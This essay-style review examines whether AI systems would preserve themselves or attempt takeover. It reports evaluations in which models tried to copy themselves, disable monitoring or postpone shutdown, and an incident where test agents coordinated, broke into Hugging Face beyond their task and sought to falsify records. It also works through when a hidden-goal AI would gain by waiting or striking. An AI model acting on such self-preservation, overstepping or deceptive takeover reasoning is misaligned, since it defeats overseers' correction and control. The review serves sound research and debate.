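An Apollo Research evaluation published in December 2024 shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on the goal researchers give it. Apollo gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages saying that another model would soon replace it. According to Chin, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2% of tests, and tried to disable its monitoring in about 5%. Without the strong wording, attempts to disable monitoring fell below 1%. Apollo presented this as a test of what o1 could do under pressure, not of what it would normally do.

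### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

A puzzle about shutdown may make a model more suspicious than ordinary work does. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and asked models to respond. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: software repairs, command-line tasks and conversations with real developers. Testing seven models with six kinds of request at ten points of interruption produced 63,000 tests. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

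Models failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on developer conversations. Every model failed to comply in at least one test, and the openly available Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate in any setting, at 11.7% on command-line tasks.

Rates were much higher in a smaller set of tests in which the agents couldn't check who had sent the request. On command-line tasks, Qwen's rate reached 47.5%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 went from zero to 23%. Some of this may be justified caution, because an attacker could also tell an agent to stop. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Qwen obeyed none.

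The stated reasons were mostly about the request or the task. On command-line tasks, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, and another 22% prioritised the task. Kimi K3 confirmed that one request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a completed repair. In another case, it treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to work faster. These explanations are incomplete evidence of what drove the behaviour, and about half of the non-compliant responses on software repairs gave no reason.

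The models' responses to different kinds of request also fit a habit of finishing tasks. In all three settings, models complied most when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. That removed the reason to finish the task, but an AI that wanted to keep running for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist as before. However, the cancellation message, unlike most of the others, didn't mention termination, so a model might not have recognised it as a threat to its survival.

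### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also taking a test, but the break-in was real. The most detailed account of their reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts, most of them from an internal research model and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol.

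OpenAI had given the agents exercises from ExploitGym, in which an agent must use one specific flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

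The agents soon discovered how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer obtained that way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the answers would have passed. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

METR used AI agents to label the motives that 100 of the attackers expressed as they joined. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 wanted infrastructure or login details more generally, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail, and they warn that their AI analysts made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying.

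The attackers often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few considered alerting a human, but METR found none that tried.

Many of these agents put little weight on their own survival. Their joint projects relied on volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's task or end its run. One agent told another to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", and the second agent went ahead. Some volunteers thought they had little to lose because they believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing. An agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then concluded that its sacrifice was rational. Another withdrew from an experiment because taking part might have kept it from passing. In these cases the agents valued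 their runs mostly for how much they could still help the agent or the group pass the test.

### A lasting goal or a goal within the test?

One could read the incident as evidence of goals that outlast any single agent. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with more time left, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some wanted to increase the group's general abilities. This resembles Bostrom's point that software can have reason to preserve a goal without preserving any particular copy of itself. In Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), one investigator describes the projects as lasting several agent "lifetimes".

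Those lifetimes lasted hours or days, though, and the shared aim was still to pass the test. Agents looked for ways to falsify their own records, but METR found that they did so to fool the scorer and only rarely reasoned about hiding from people. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which could explain why they altruistically took on one another's assignments.

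Cotra writes that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to "play the long game". She is still alarmed, because she thinks they easily could have if they had been focused on fooling human investigators. She personally thinks another jump of this size in cooperation, deceptiveness and the reach of misaligned goals could motivate agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. The incident is evidence that a goal confined to a test can lead to serious crimes and large-scale cooperation, but it is much weaker evidence that the agents cared what happened after the test.

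### Task length and goal length

METR also publishes a measure called the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with an eight-hour time horizon would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though the model itself might finish in twenty minutes. The time horizon does not measure how far ahead an AI plans, although it is easy to mistake it for that.

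The measure therefore concerns ability, because the testers choose the goal and a model's score doesn't depend on whether it cares about anything beyond the end of the task. A builder who can manage a three-year project may lose all interest in the bridge once the client has paid. Similarly, an AI with a long time horizon could have no lasting goal, while one with a short time horizon could have a lasting goal but lack the ability to pursue it.

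The two may still be connected through training. Chin points out that developers want persistence because an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for a long project, but a persistent agent can also resist when a person tries to correct it. The commenter who defended the worry about instrumental convergence expects this kind of reasoning to strengthen as developers train models on longer tasks, though a higher time horizon wouldn't confirm that prediction.

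To test directly how far ahead a model's goals extend, researchers would have to vary how far away a threat was. They could tell a model that something would disable it tonight, next year or in thirty years, and see whether it would accept doing worse at its current task to prevent this. They would then need to repeat the test with unrelated tasks to check that any concern for the future came from the model and not from the instructions. The shutdown and blackmail experiments had other purposes, and their threats were immediate or a few hours away.

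Even the evidence for short-term self-preservation is limited. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of capabilities and tendencies that could contribute to a loss of control. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use. The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't establish what later systems would do.

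The experiments and the July incident support a modest version of premise 1, that some AI systems sometimes protect their ability to continue, usually for the sake of their current task. They provide little direct evidence for or against goals that span years. Such a goal could also go undetected if the AI expected to do better by complying for now.

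## In what order would such an AI act, and when would it gain by waiting?

An AI with a lasting goal that its developers would reject must choose when to act on it. People can stop it if it acts too early, but they may replace it if it waits too long. The choice matters for the shared-interest argument because a waiting AI would still need electricity and chips, which would give it a reason to keep civilisation running, though that reason might last only as long as the wait.

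Nobody has seen an AI carry out such a plan, so writers on the subject have worked out possible sequences by asking what a capable planner with a hidden goal would do.

### Bostrom's four phases

The best-known sequence comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which divides an AI takeover into four phases:

1. *Before self-improvement.* Researchers build an AI and do most of the work of improving it, with growing help from the AI.
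2. *Self-improvement.* The AI does most of this work itself, and its abilities grow quickly until it is superintelligent.
3. *Hidden preparation.* The AI draws up a long-term plan while pretending to share people's goals. If they have confined it, it escapes.
4. *Open action.* The AI carries out the plan without hiding it, perhaps killing people at the outset so that they can't oppose it.

Such an AI would improve itself before it began preparing, because it could then make better plans. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI to take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI wouldn't need all six at the start. If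 it were good enough at AI research, for example, it could give itself social skills.

An AI might reverse this order if it expected self-improvement to change its goal. Training by its developers could also change the goal while they were still doing most of the work of improving it. If the AI understood this, it would have a reason to hide its goal long before it became superintelligent. It could then start preparing in secret before self-improvement began and continue throughout it.

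Such an AI would prepare before acting openly, because people who discovered its goal could still shut it down or retrain it. Once they no longer could, hiding would bring no benefit and would still take work. An AI posing as a helpful accountant, for instance, would have to keep doing the accounts. The AI might skip the preparation if its developers were about to replace it, since it would then have little to lose. It might also stop pretending if it could get more by telling people what it wanted and bargaining for it.

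*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence would bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a person to a person and a mouse. Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since the elephant has a far bigger brain but doesn't rule over mice. A member of the reading group added that people have become vastly more capable over the past 20,000 years, mostly by accumulating tools, writing and knowledge rather than by becoming more intelligent. If power works this way, a newly superintelligent AI would still need time to gather knowledge and equipment, so the period of hidden preparation could be long.

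### Independence before conflict

An AI that began killing people while they still ran the power stations would soon lose its electricity. A variant of Bostrom's sequence therefore adds a step before any open conflict, in which the AI becomes independent of people. Ajeya Cotra defines *self-sufficient AI* as AI systems plus machines and industry that could maintain and copy themselves if every human died. Until it reached that point, an AI planning such a conflict would gain by waiting, because the people who might resist it would also be the people keeping it running.

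Takeover doesn't require killing anyone, so an AI might instead gain control first and then have people build the robots and factories that would replace them. This could be quicker than building them in secret, since the AI could direct whole industries to the task. But it would have to keep people working in the meantime, through persuasion, payment or force.

Alternatively, people might do most of the preparation themselves. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, thinks the most likely route to catastrophe starts with very widespread use of AI. In his scenario, AI systems design and run factories and data centres, write most code, and would fight any war. They also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because people can no longer follow events in detail. Christiano expects even a good future to reach a point where AI systems could take over if they all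 acted together, so the outcome depends on whether they want to. An AI in this world would gain by waiting even if it did nothing to prepare, because companies and governments would be handing over control for their own reasons.

It might also have to wait for the other AIs. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman points out that many safety plans rely on some AIs to police others. The others could stop an AI that rebelled alone, but none would intervene if they all wanted a takeover and acted at the same moment. The best time for an AI to act would therefore depend on when the others would join it.

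### When would a takeover be worth attempting?

An AI that could follow one of these sequences might have no reason to start. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has set out the conditions under which attempting a takeover would be rational by the AI's own standards. Some concern its abilities. It has to be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. It also has to consider takeover as an option, which people don't do when they pursue an ordinary goal such as getting coffee.

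Other conditions concern the AI's goals. As with self-preservation, the goals have to be about the world and extend into the future, but here they have to extend far enough for a takeover to succeed and then be of some use.

For an AI that meets these conditions, the decision depends mainly on four quantities: the chance of success (p), the value of success (S), the value of failure (F), and the value of the best peaceful alternative (B). All the values are by the AI's own standards. If it simply compares averages weighted by probability, it will attempt a takeover only if:

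p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

For example, an AI that rates success at 100, failure at 0 and peaceful cooperation at 60 gains by acting only if its chance of success is above 60%. If it rates failure at −100 instead, the chance must be above 80%.

Carlsmith also allows for *inhibitions*, which are things the AI would rather not do to gain power, such as lying or killing. An AI might want power but be unwilling to kill anyone to get it.

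According to Carlsmith, the classic argument that a misaligned AI would take over relies heavily on the assumption that takeover would be very easy, and that many different routes would almost certainly succeed. The AI could then ignore how bad failure would be, because it would almost never fail. Its inhibitions would hardly matter either, since an AI that refused to lie could choose a route that needed no lies, or one that didn't count as lying by its own definition. Even a slight benefit would be reason enough to take over the world, as in Bostrom's example of the AI that keeps checking its paperclips.

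A slight benefit no longer justifies a takeover once the attempt has a real chance of failing. Suppose an AI wants a single paperclip to exist and is 99.9% sure it has made one. Taking over the world to check could make it 99.99% sure. But if the attempt carries a 1% risk that people will shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip, the chance that the paperclip exists at the end falls to about 99%, so the AI would do better to leave the world alone.

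A successful takeover may also be worth less to the AI than it first appears. The AI gains much less if it has to destroy what it wants to control, and if it takes over with allies, it must share power with them. As Thorstad's objection about multiple goals suggests, the AI's other goals can count against takeover.

Technology partly determines whether conquest is more profitable than peace. Azar Gat, a historian of war, argues that war was profitable for most of human history, at least for the rulers who decided on it. By one rough estimate, three centuries of investment raised output per person in the Roman Empire by perhaps 25%. Over the same period, conquest increased the population under Roman rule from about 5 million to more than 60 million. Industrialisation made peace more profitable, because investment became far more productive and war destroyed the factories that made territory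 valuable. An AI that depended on chip factories would have the same reason to avoid a destructive war. But if it could rebuild quickly and copy its most skilled workers, it would lose much less, and conquest might become more profitable again.

The AI's attitude to risk also matters. An AI that wanted unlimited resources might stake everything on a small chance of an enormous gain, but such agents tend to ruin themselves. An AI that kept making double-or-nothing bets, each with a 51% chance of winning, would have only about a 0.1% chance of winning ten in a row. The AIs that last long enough to become powerful may therefore be the more cautious ones.

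### Can the AI afford to wait?

An AI whose chance of success is too low today might have a better chance later. Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a hostile AI could wait for years or even decades, because it wouldn't age and would lose little by waiting. Meanwhile, it could earn people's trust and become part of the systems that run energy, finance, healthcare and communications. By the time it acted, people would depend on it too heavily to resist much.

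While it waited, the AI would have good reason to keep hospitals open and the power on, much as proponents of the shared-interest argument expect. But it would do this partly to make people more dependent on it, and they would give it more control the better it looked after civilisation.

An AI that doesn't age can still lose its chance to act, because its developers can delete or change it. One essayist concludes that such an AI may have to act quickly rather than wait. Training could alter its goal at any time. If training replaced one strange goal with another, people might not notice, but it would ruin the AI's chance of achieving the original goal. The developers might also retire the model for a better one, or abandon it after a change of management. *Replacement risk* is the chance, in a given period, that people shut down, retrain or supersede an AI before it can act on its goals.

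Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that an AI values a successful takeover at 1 and failure or replacement at 0. Its chance of success is 5% if it acts now and 20% if it is still running with the same goal next year and acts then. If the risk of replacement before then is 50%, waiting is worth half of 20%, or 10%, so the AI waits. If the risk is 80%, waiting is worth a fifth of 20%, or 4%, so the AI acts now. The two options are equally good when the risk is 75%.

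Now suppose the AI could cooperate peacefully instead, and that this is guaranteed to be worth 30% as much to it as a successful takeover. Cooperation is then better than acting now or waiting a year, whichever replacement risk applies, so the AI cooperates. Cooperation would be worth less if the developers might replace the AI next year and cancel whatever they had promised it.

We can extend the example over more years to see how long the AI would wait. In the table, we assume that the chance of success keeps rising and that the replacement risk is the same every year.

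| Years the AI waits | Chance of success if it is still running | Value at 10% yearly risk | Value at 50% yearly risk | Value at 80% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 10% | 4% |
| 2 | 50% | 40.5% | 12.5% | 2% |
| 3 | 80% | 58.3% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 90% | 59% | 5.6% | 0.1% |

An AI with a 50% yearly risk does best to wait two years. At that risk, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the AI's chance of success, and after the second year it doesn't. At a 10% yearly risk, the AI would still gain slightly by waiting for the fourth year. It would also turn down the peaceful alternative worth 30%, even though that is better than every option in the two columns for higher risks. An offer that would satisfy an AI in a hurry might not satisfy a patient one, which could cooperate for a few years and take over later.

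If developers retrain and replace their models often, a hidden plan is less likely to survive, but an AI that has one has more reason to act early. The essayist thinks the first serious attempt might come from an AI that was still worse than people at many kinds of thinking. People would have a better chance of defeating such an AI than one that had prepared for years.

The example also assumes that failure is no worse for the AI than replacement, so an AI that expects its developers to replace it has nothing to lose by acting. Suppose instead that it values failure at −0.1, because alarmed developers would also remove other systems with the same goal. Acting now would then be worth 0.05 − 0.095 = −0.045, so the AI would no longer act now, even with a replacement risk of 80%.

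### Would a real AI reason this way?

An AI barely capable of attempting a takeover might be bad at judging when to try. A commenter on the essay expects some such systems to act early and others to wait, whether or not it makes sense for them. Another commenter replies that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably be quite rational overall. But an AI could be good at predicting the world and still be bad at reasoning about its own future versions, since its training may have given it little practice at this.

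Waiting also requires a goal that survives retraining. Researchers call it *deceptive alignment* when an AI behaves as its developers want during training while keeping a different goal. Even if the AI's good behaviour left nothing to correct, training could still change that goal by accident while improving something else, because nothing in the process would preserve it. The AI might try to steer its own training to prevent this, but researchers who have studied the idea think it would be extremely difficult.

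The AI could tolerate small changes to its goal if it became more capable in return. However, small changes can add up. After each one, an AI with a slightly different goal would decide whether to accept the next. The result might be a goal that the original AI would have fought to avoid.

It may be hard for training to produce an AI that behaves well only when people are watching. In *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*, Shulman says that a perfect AI might behave this way because it could always tell whether people would catch it. Less capable systems will make mistakes, especially if developers stage opportunities to misbehave and look inside the model for signs of lying. An AI that often guessed wrong might do better by behaving well all the time.

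Instead of waiting or attacking, an AI could trade with people, campaign for legal rights or argue publicly for its values. If it wanted paperclips, for example, it could earn money and buy them. The risk of being replaced matters less if it chooses persuasion, because its writings could keep influencing people after its developers had deleted it. Some critics of takeover scenarios expect an AI to prefer these peaceful methods unless it is stronger than the rest of the world combined. War is wasteful, and an AI that started one would also have to fight other AIs whose goals it threatened.

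In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that giving AIs property rights would make them more reluctant to undermine the security of property, for instance by stealing everything people own. People still might not stay in charge, since AIs might come to own most of the world's wealth legally.

### What would we see beforehand?

If misaligned AIs are patient and good at hiding, developers should find few problems where the AIs expect them to look and more where the AIs think nobody will look. Misbehaviour in ordinary tests might become rarer as models become more capable, but successful safety training would have the same effect. A patient AI that still needed electricity and an AI that cared about people would both keep the power grid running, so we couldn't tell from a long record of reliable service which one we had.

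Impatient AIs would be easier to spot because they would make clumsy attempts to take over even with little chance of success, particularly when their developers were about to replace them. Evidence for this from shutdown tests is mixed. A warning of permanent shutdown made models resist more in Palisade's test but not in Google DeepMind's. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted rashly, but they weren't trying to take over before someone replaced them.

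AIs that preferred to bargain would tell us that their goals differed from ours, and might ask for money, rights or influence. However, developers would probably train them not to make such demands, or replace the ones that did. This could leave mainly the AIs that hid their goals well, so we couldn't conclude that AIs wanted nothing just because none made demands.

Christiano describes a similar problem with punishing bad behaviour in training. An AI might learn to avoid bad behaviour always or only when people would notice, and he finds it unclear which is more likely. If it learned to avoid detection, it might stop making small attempts, because they would only expose it. We therefore can't count on steadily larger warnings. Even so, Christiano thought that if the problem was real, researchers would probably get clear experimental evidence of it in advance.

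EleutherAI, a research group, has built a mathematical model of how people might gradually lose control over AI, without a moment at which AIs stop waiting and act. The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI systems into cooperative and uncooperative work. Each kind tends to produce more of itself, and cooperative work also produces some uncooperative systems by accident. People and cooperative AIs find and correct part of the problem. With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that the group treats as high risk.

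That figure is far from certain. Halving the estimated accident rate brings the share just below 10%. The model also assumes that all misbehaviour is the kind that spreads to later systems, which EleutherAI acknowledges isn't true today.

In the model, observed misbehaviour usually rises with the true amount, even though uncooperative systems weaken supervision. But for every safe path there is a dangerous one that looks almost the same, and people may not have much time to tell them apart. On the typical failing path, the uncooperative share passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI begins to contribute as much as people do to AI development. On the fastest paths, this takes about five months.

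EleutherAI recommends keeping old AI models and retesting them with newer methods to see how much misbehaviour the original tests missed. If the theoretical model is correct, newer tests will find more misbehaviour in the same AI. The group sees some support for this in Anthropic's published results for its own models.

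## What would delay cost an AI that wanted to expand into space?

An AI that no longer feared replacement could still have a reason to hurry, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach every year. But the yearly loss is less than a billionth of the reachable total, so an AI that cared about the distant future as much as the present would lose almost nothing by starting late and far more by failing. An impatient AI, or one with rivals, might do better to rush.

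This is the most speculative part of the debate, because it concerns machines that nobody has built and periods longer than the age of the Earth.

### Sending probes to other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated what it would take to send self-copying machines to every galaxy still within reach. They wanted to know how puzzled we should be that we see no aliens. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task.

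Armstrong and Sandberg think a 30-gram machine containing an AI could land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. They base this on the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram yet grows into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Their upper limit for the machine's weight is 500 tons, the weight of a self-copying machine an engineer designed in 1980.

The energy would come from the Sun. Starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, machines would dig up the planet and turn about half of it into solar collectors. Each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next, so the work would speed up, and the planet would be completely dismantled in 31 years. Electromagnetic launchers would then fire the probes straight at their target galaxies. Each probe would need a rocket only to slow down when it arrived.

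Faster probes can reach more galaxies before expansion carries them away, but they are harder to stop.

| How the probe slows down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy, 30-gram machines | The same, 500-ton machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
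| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2 hours 19 minutes | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The times cover only the launches. The longest flights would take billions of years.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the weakest. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing just over a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. They calculate that about 31 probes would have to set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies. That number rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would require more than 700 trillion probes.

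An AI could not expand on this scale until it no longer needed people to run its power stations.

### How fast galaxies move out of reach

In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that even light leaving Earth today can reach only galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years. These make up less than 5% of the galaxies we can see. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will cut off our group of 55 galaxies from all the others.

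Measured in today's distances, light that leaves next year will travel one light year less far than light that leaves now. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so losing one light year from the first of these figures, 16.5 billion, removes about three parts in 16.5 billion of the reachable volume, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord's *The precipice* (2020) gives about one part in five billion, and he argues that this relative loss is what matters, even though whole galaxies become unreachable each year.

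In *To reduce astronomical waste*, Armstrong estimates that each year of delay would lose slightly more than one galaxy, out of the roughly four billion that the fastest probes could reach. He calls even a million years of delay a rounding error. Stars also burn fuel during the delay, but most of a star's energy is in its mass, which a very advanced civilisation might be able to use later. Even if an AI could use only sunlight, the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so each year of waiting would waste about one part in 10 billion of its total light.

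These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord describes the model as well supported but not settled. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, a 2026 post that sketches a timeline of the far future, warns that a revised understanding of physics could change the whole scenario.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

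In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had already asked what such losses imply for humanity. He estimated that humanity loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives with every second it delays settling our local supercluster of galaxies. This seems to give utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, an overwhelming reason to hurry.

Bostrom argued against hurrying because it might increase *existential risk*, the risk of a disaster that wipes out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limits its future. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could speed up or slow down expansion by only years or decades. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

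To see where this number comes from, suppose that each year of delay loses a fraction f of everything within reach. Let p be the chance of success without the delay and q the chance after waiting T years. Waiting is better if:

q × (1 − f)^T > p

If f is a billionth, a delay of 10 million years loses 1%, which is about the most it would be worth losing to raise the chance of success from 99% to 100%. If the chance starts at 50%, an extra percentage point makes success 2% more likely, which justifies waiting up to about 20 million years. With Ord's figure of one part in five billion, the waits are five times as long.

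The same calculation can apply to an AI. Suppose one wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible and values resources in proportion to their amount, so two galaxies are worth twice as much to it as one. It could start expanding in 50 years with a 90% chance of success, or spend 1,000 years preparing and raise the chance to 91%. By waiting the extra 950 years, it would lose about a millionth of the resources it could reach. The better chance of success would be worth more than ten thousand times as much as that loss, so the AI would choose the safer, slower option.

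Developing faster probes would also take time. Probes travelling at 99% of light speed could reach about 36 times as many galaxies as probes travelling at 50%, so Armstrong recommends more research before launching any.

Even a patient AI might want the solar system early. Readers of Armstrong's post pointed out that nearby resources would speed up the research. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) likewise finds that expanding slowly nearby is an effective way to gather resources for faster expansion later. Spreading out can also provide security. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a nearby supernova could destroy a civilisation based around only a few stars. Similarly, an AI with copies on several planets would be harder to shut down than one on Earth alone.

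### Impatient AIs

The calculation so far treats a galaxy gained in a million years as being as valuable as one gained today. An agent's *discount rate* is the percentage by which it values an outcome less for each year of delay. Even a low rate greatly reduces how long an AI would wait for a 1% improvement in its chance of success.

| Yearly discount rate | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|
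| None | About 10 million years |
| 0.001% | About 1,000 years |
| 0.1% | About 10 years |
| 1% | About 1 year |
| 10% | About 5 weeks |

The first row uses a yearly loss of a billionth. In the other rows, we can ignore this loss because discounting matters so much more.

An AI with a discount rate of 1% a year would also take risks that a patient AI would refuse. Suppose it could seize power now with a 60% chance of success, or in 30 years with an 80% chance. Discounted over 30 years, the 80% chance is worth about as much to the AI as a 59% chance today, so it acts now.

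This AI would have almost no interest in other galaxies. It would value something 1,000 years away at about one 23,000th as much as the same thing today, and even light takes about 2.5 million years to reach the nearest large galaxy. It would hurry to get resources on Earth and around the Sun instead.

An AI that planned to reach distant galaxies would therefore need a discount rate very close to zero. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) make the same point about civilisations in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. They expect only patient civilisations to act on the largest scales, because others would never begin projects that take so long. They add that a mind running on a computer could pause itself. If it discounted only the time it experienced, pausing for a million years would barely reduce the value it placed on a later reward.

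A yearly risk of being replaced makes waiting less attractive to an AI in the same way a discount rate does. But the AI can reduce that risk by making itself more secure, whereas its discount rate is part of what it wants.

Some goals also have deadlines. Bostrom notes that people who care mainly about those already alive have more reason to want fast progress, because those already alive might otherwise die before benefiting. Similarly, if an AI's only goal were to cure a patient with a year to live, a plan certain to work in two years would be useless.

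### Modest goals

An AI's goal might also require much less than every galaxy. Suppose its goal is to preserve a record of every human language, and one star could power its archive for billions of years. Losing distant galaxies would not affect that goal, so the AI would have even less reason to hurry into space.

Many goals might fall in between, with each additional resource worth less than the one before. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. If an AI valued the solar system at 99 and all the other galaxies together at 1, it wouldn't accept more than a 1% risk of losing the solar system to get the other galaxies. But people live in the solar system, so an AI with no interest in distant galaxies could still want control of Earth.

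Sandberg and colleagues think civilisations with limited goals might be content to stay at home, but warn that this would be risky if more expansive civilisations existed. An AI with modest goals might therefore expand anyway, to keep others from surrounding it.

### Rivals

Several commenters on Armstrong's post objected that his advice to take one's time works only for someone without competitors. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that a rival will claim everything first, a 1% improvement in the AI's chance of success justifies waiting only about ten years. A discount rate of 0.1% gives the same result.

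How much a delay matters depends largely on where the rival is. Suppose the rival launches probes at 95% of light speed, and the AI launches probes at 99% a million years later. The AI's probes would catch up after about 24 million light years, a tiny part of the distance they could eventually cover. The head start matters much more if the rival is nearby, because it could stop the AI from launching at all.

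According to Sandberg, when two groups from the same species race to settle the universe and can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources shuts the other out completely. An AI that expected to fall behind would have a strong reason to act early, or to strike a bargain while it still had something to offer. In a discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one reader thinks that whoever first starts to surround the Sun with solar collectors would probably gain a decisive advantage. Another points out that one argument for such an advantage assumes an actor that begins with more than half of all resources and refuses to trade.

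Fear alone could start a race to expand into space. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine civilisations that would all be happy to leave the universe empty but can't be sure the others will. Sending out probes takes few resources, so each might do it as a precaution, which the others would see as an attack. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that such "police probes" could stay in other galaxies, using almost no resources, to prevent anyone else from taking over.

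### Waiting for a colder universe

An AI that had gathered its resources might still gain by waiting to use them. Sandberg and colleagues propose that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations are *aestivating* (sleeping through a hot season) until the universe is colder.

Their reasoning starts with the cost of computing. Computers make errors, and correcting an error requires erasing information. According to a result in physics called *Landauer's principle*, erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least this much energy:

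E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is a constant and ln 2 is about 0.69. The same energy allows more erasures in colder surroundings. Faint radiation left over from the early universe keeps empty space at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. As space expands, this temperature will fall for about 1.4 trillion years, until it reaches a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A given amount of energy would then allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does now.

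An AI that wanted to do as much computing as possible would therefore expand early, before other galaxies moved out of reach, and then lie dormant while the universe cooled. It might wake well before the universe reached its minimum temperature. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that after around 270 billion years, when the temperature has fallen to about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, further cooling would do little more to prevent errors. By then, the same amount of energy would allow about 300 million times as much computing as it does today.

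Even waiting for the universe to cool would take extraordinary patience. Its temperature will eventually halve about every 12 billion years, and each halving will double the computation that a given amount of energy can support. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only for an agent that values something 12 billion years away at more than half of what it would be worth today.

A sleeping AI might still interfere with others. Sandberg and colleagues expect a civilisation in this position to leave machines on guard to stop others wasting its resources while it slept. The machines might, for example, ban younger civilisations from launching self-copying probes.

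In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply that the AI wouldn't need to wait. Erasing information moves disorder somewhere else, and the original argument is based on the assumption that the disorder must go into the radiation that fills space. But an AI could put it into matter it already controls.

For example, suppose the AI has a hot object and a cold one. An engine running on the temperature difference could power the erasures and push the disorder into the cold object until both objects were equally warm. The number of erasures would depend only on the two objects, however cold the rest of the universe was. With an ideal engine, the AI could do this now without giving up any later gain, because it could still move the disorder out into the rest of the universe if that became colder.

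Bennett and colleagues conclude that an AI would have no reason to wait while there was still matter it could reach but did not control, or any such difference left to use. They also find another reason to expand, because the AI could use otherwise worthless matter to build sealed containers around some of today's radiation. As the space outside cooled, the radiation inside would stay warmer and could run an engine.

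Their reply removes the main reason to sleep, but it assumes ideal engines and a simplified universe. They warn that a more realistic model might undermine both sides' arguments. Neither strategy would let an AI continue forever. Krauss and Starkman conclude in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that every civilisation will eventually end if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

Whether an AI planned to compute now or later, it would have a reason to control as much matter as possible and to stop others from using it, so both sides of this dispute have similar implications for people.

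### Peace or the removal of threats

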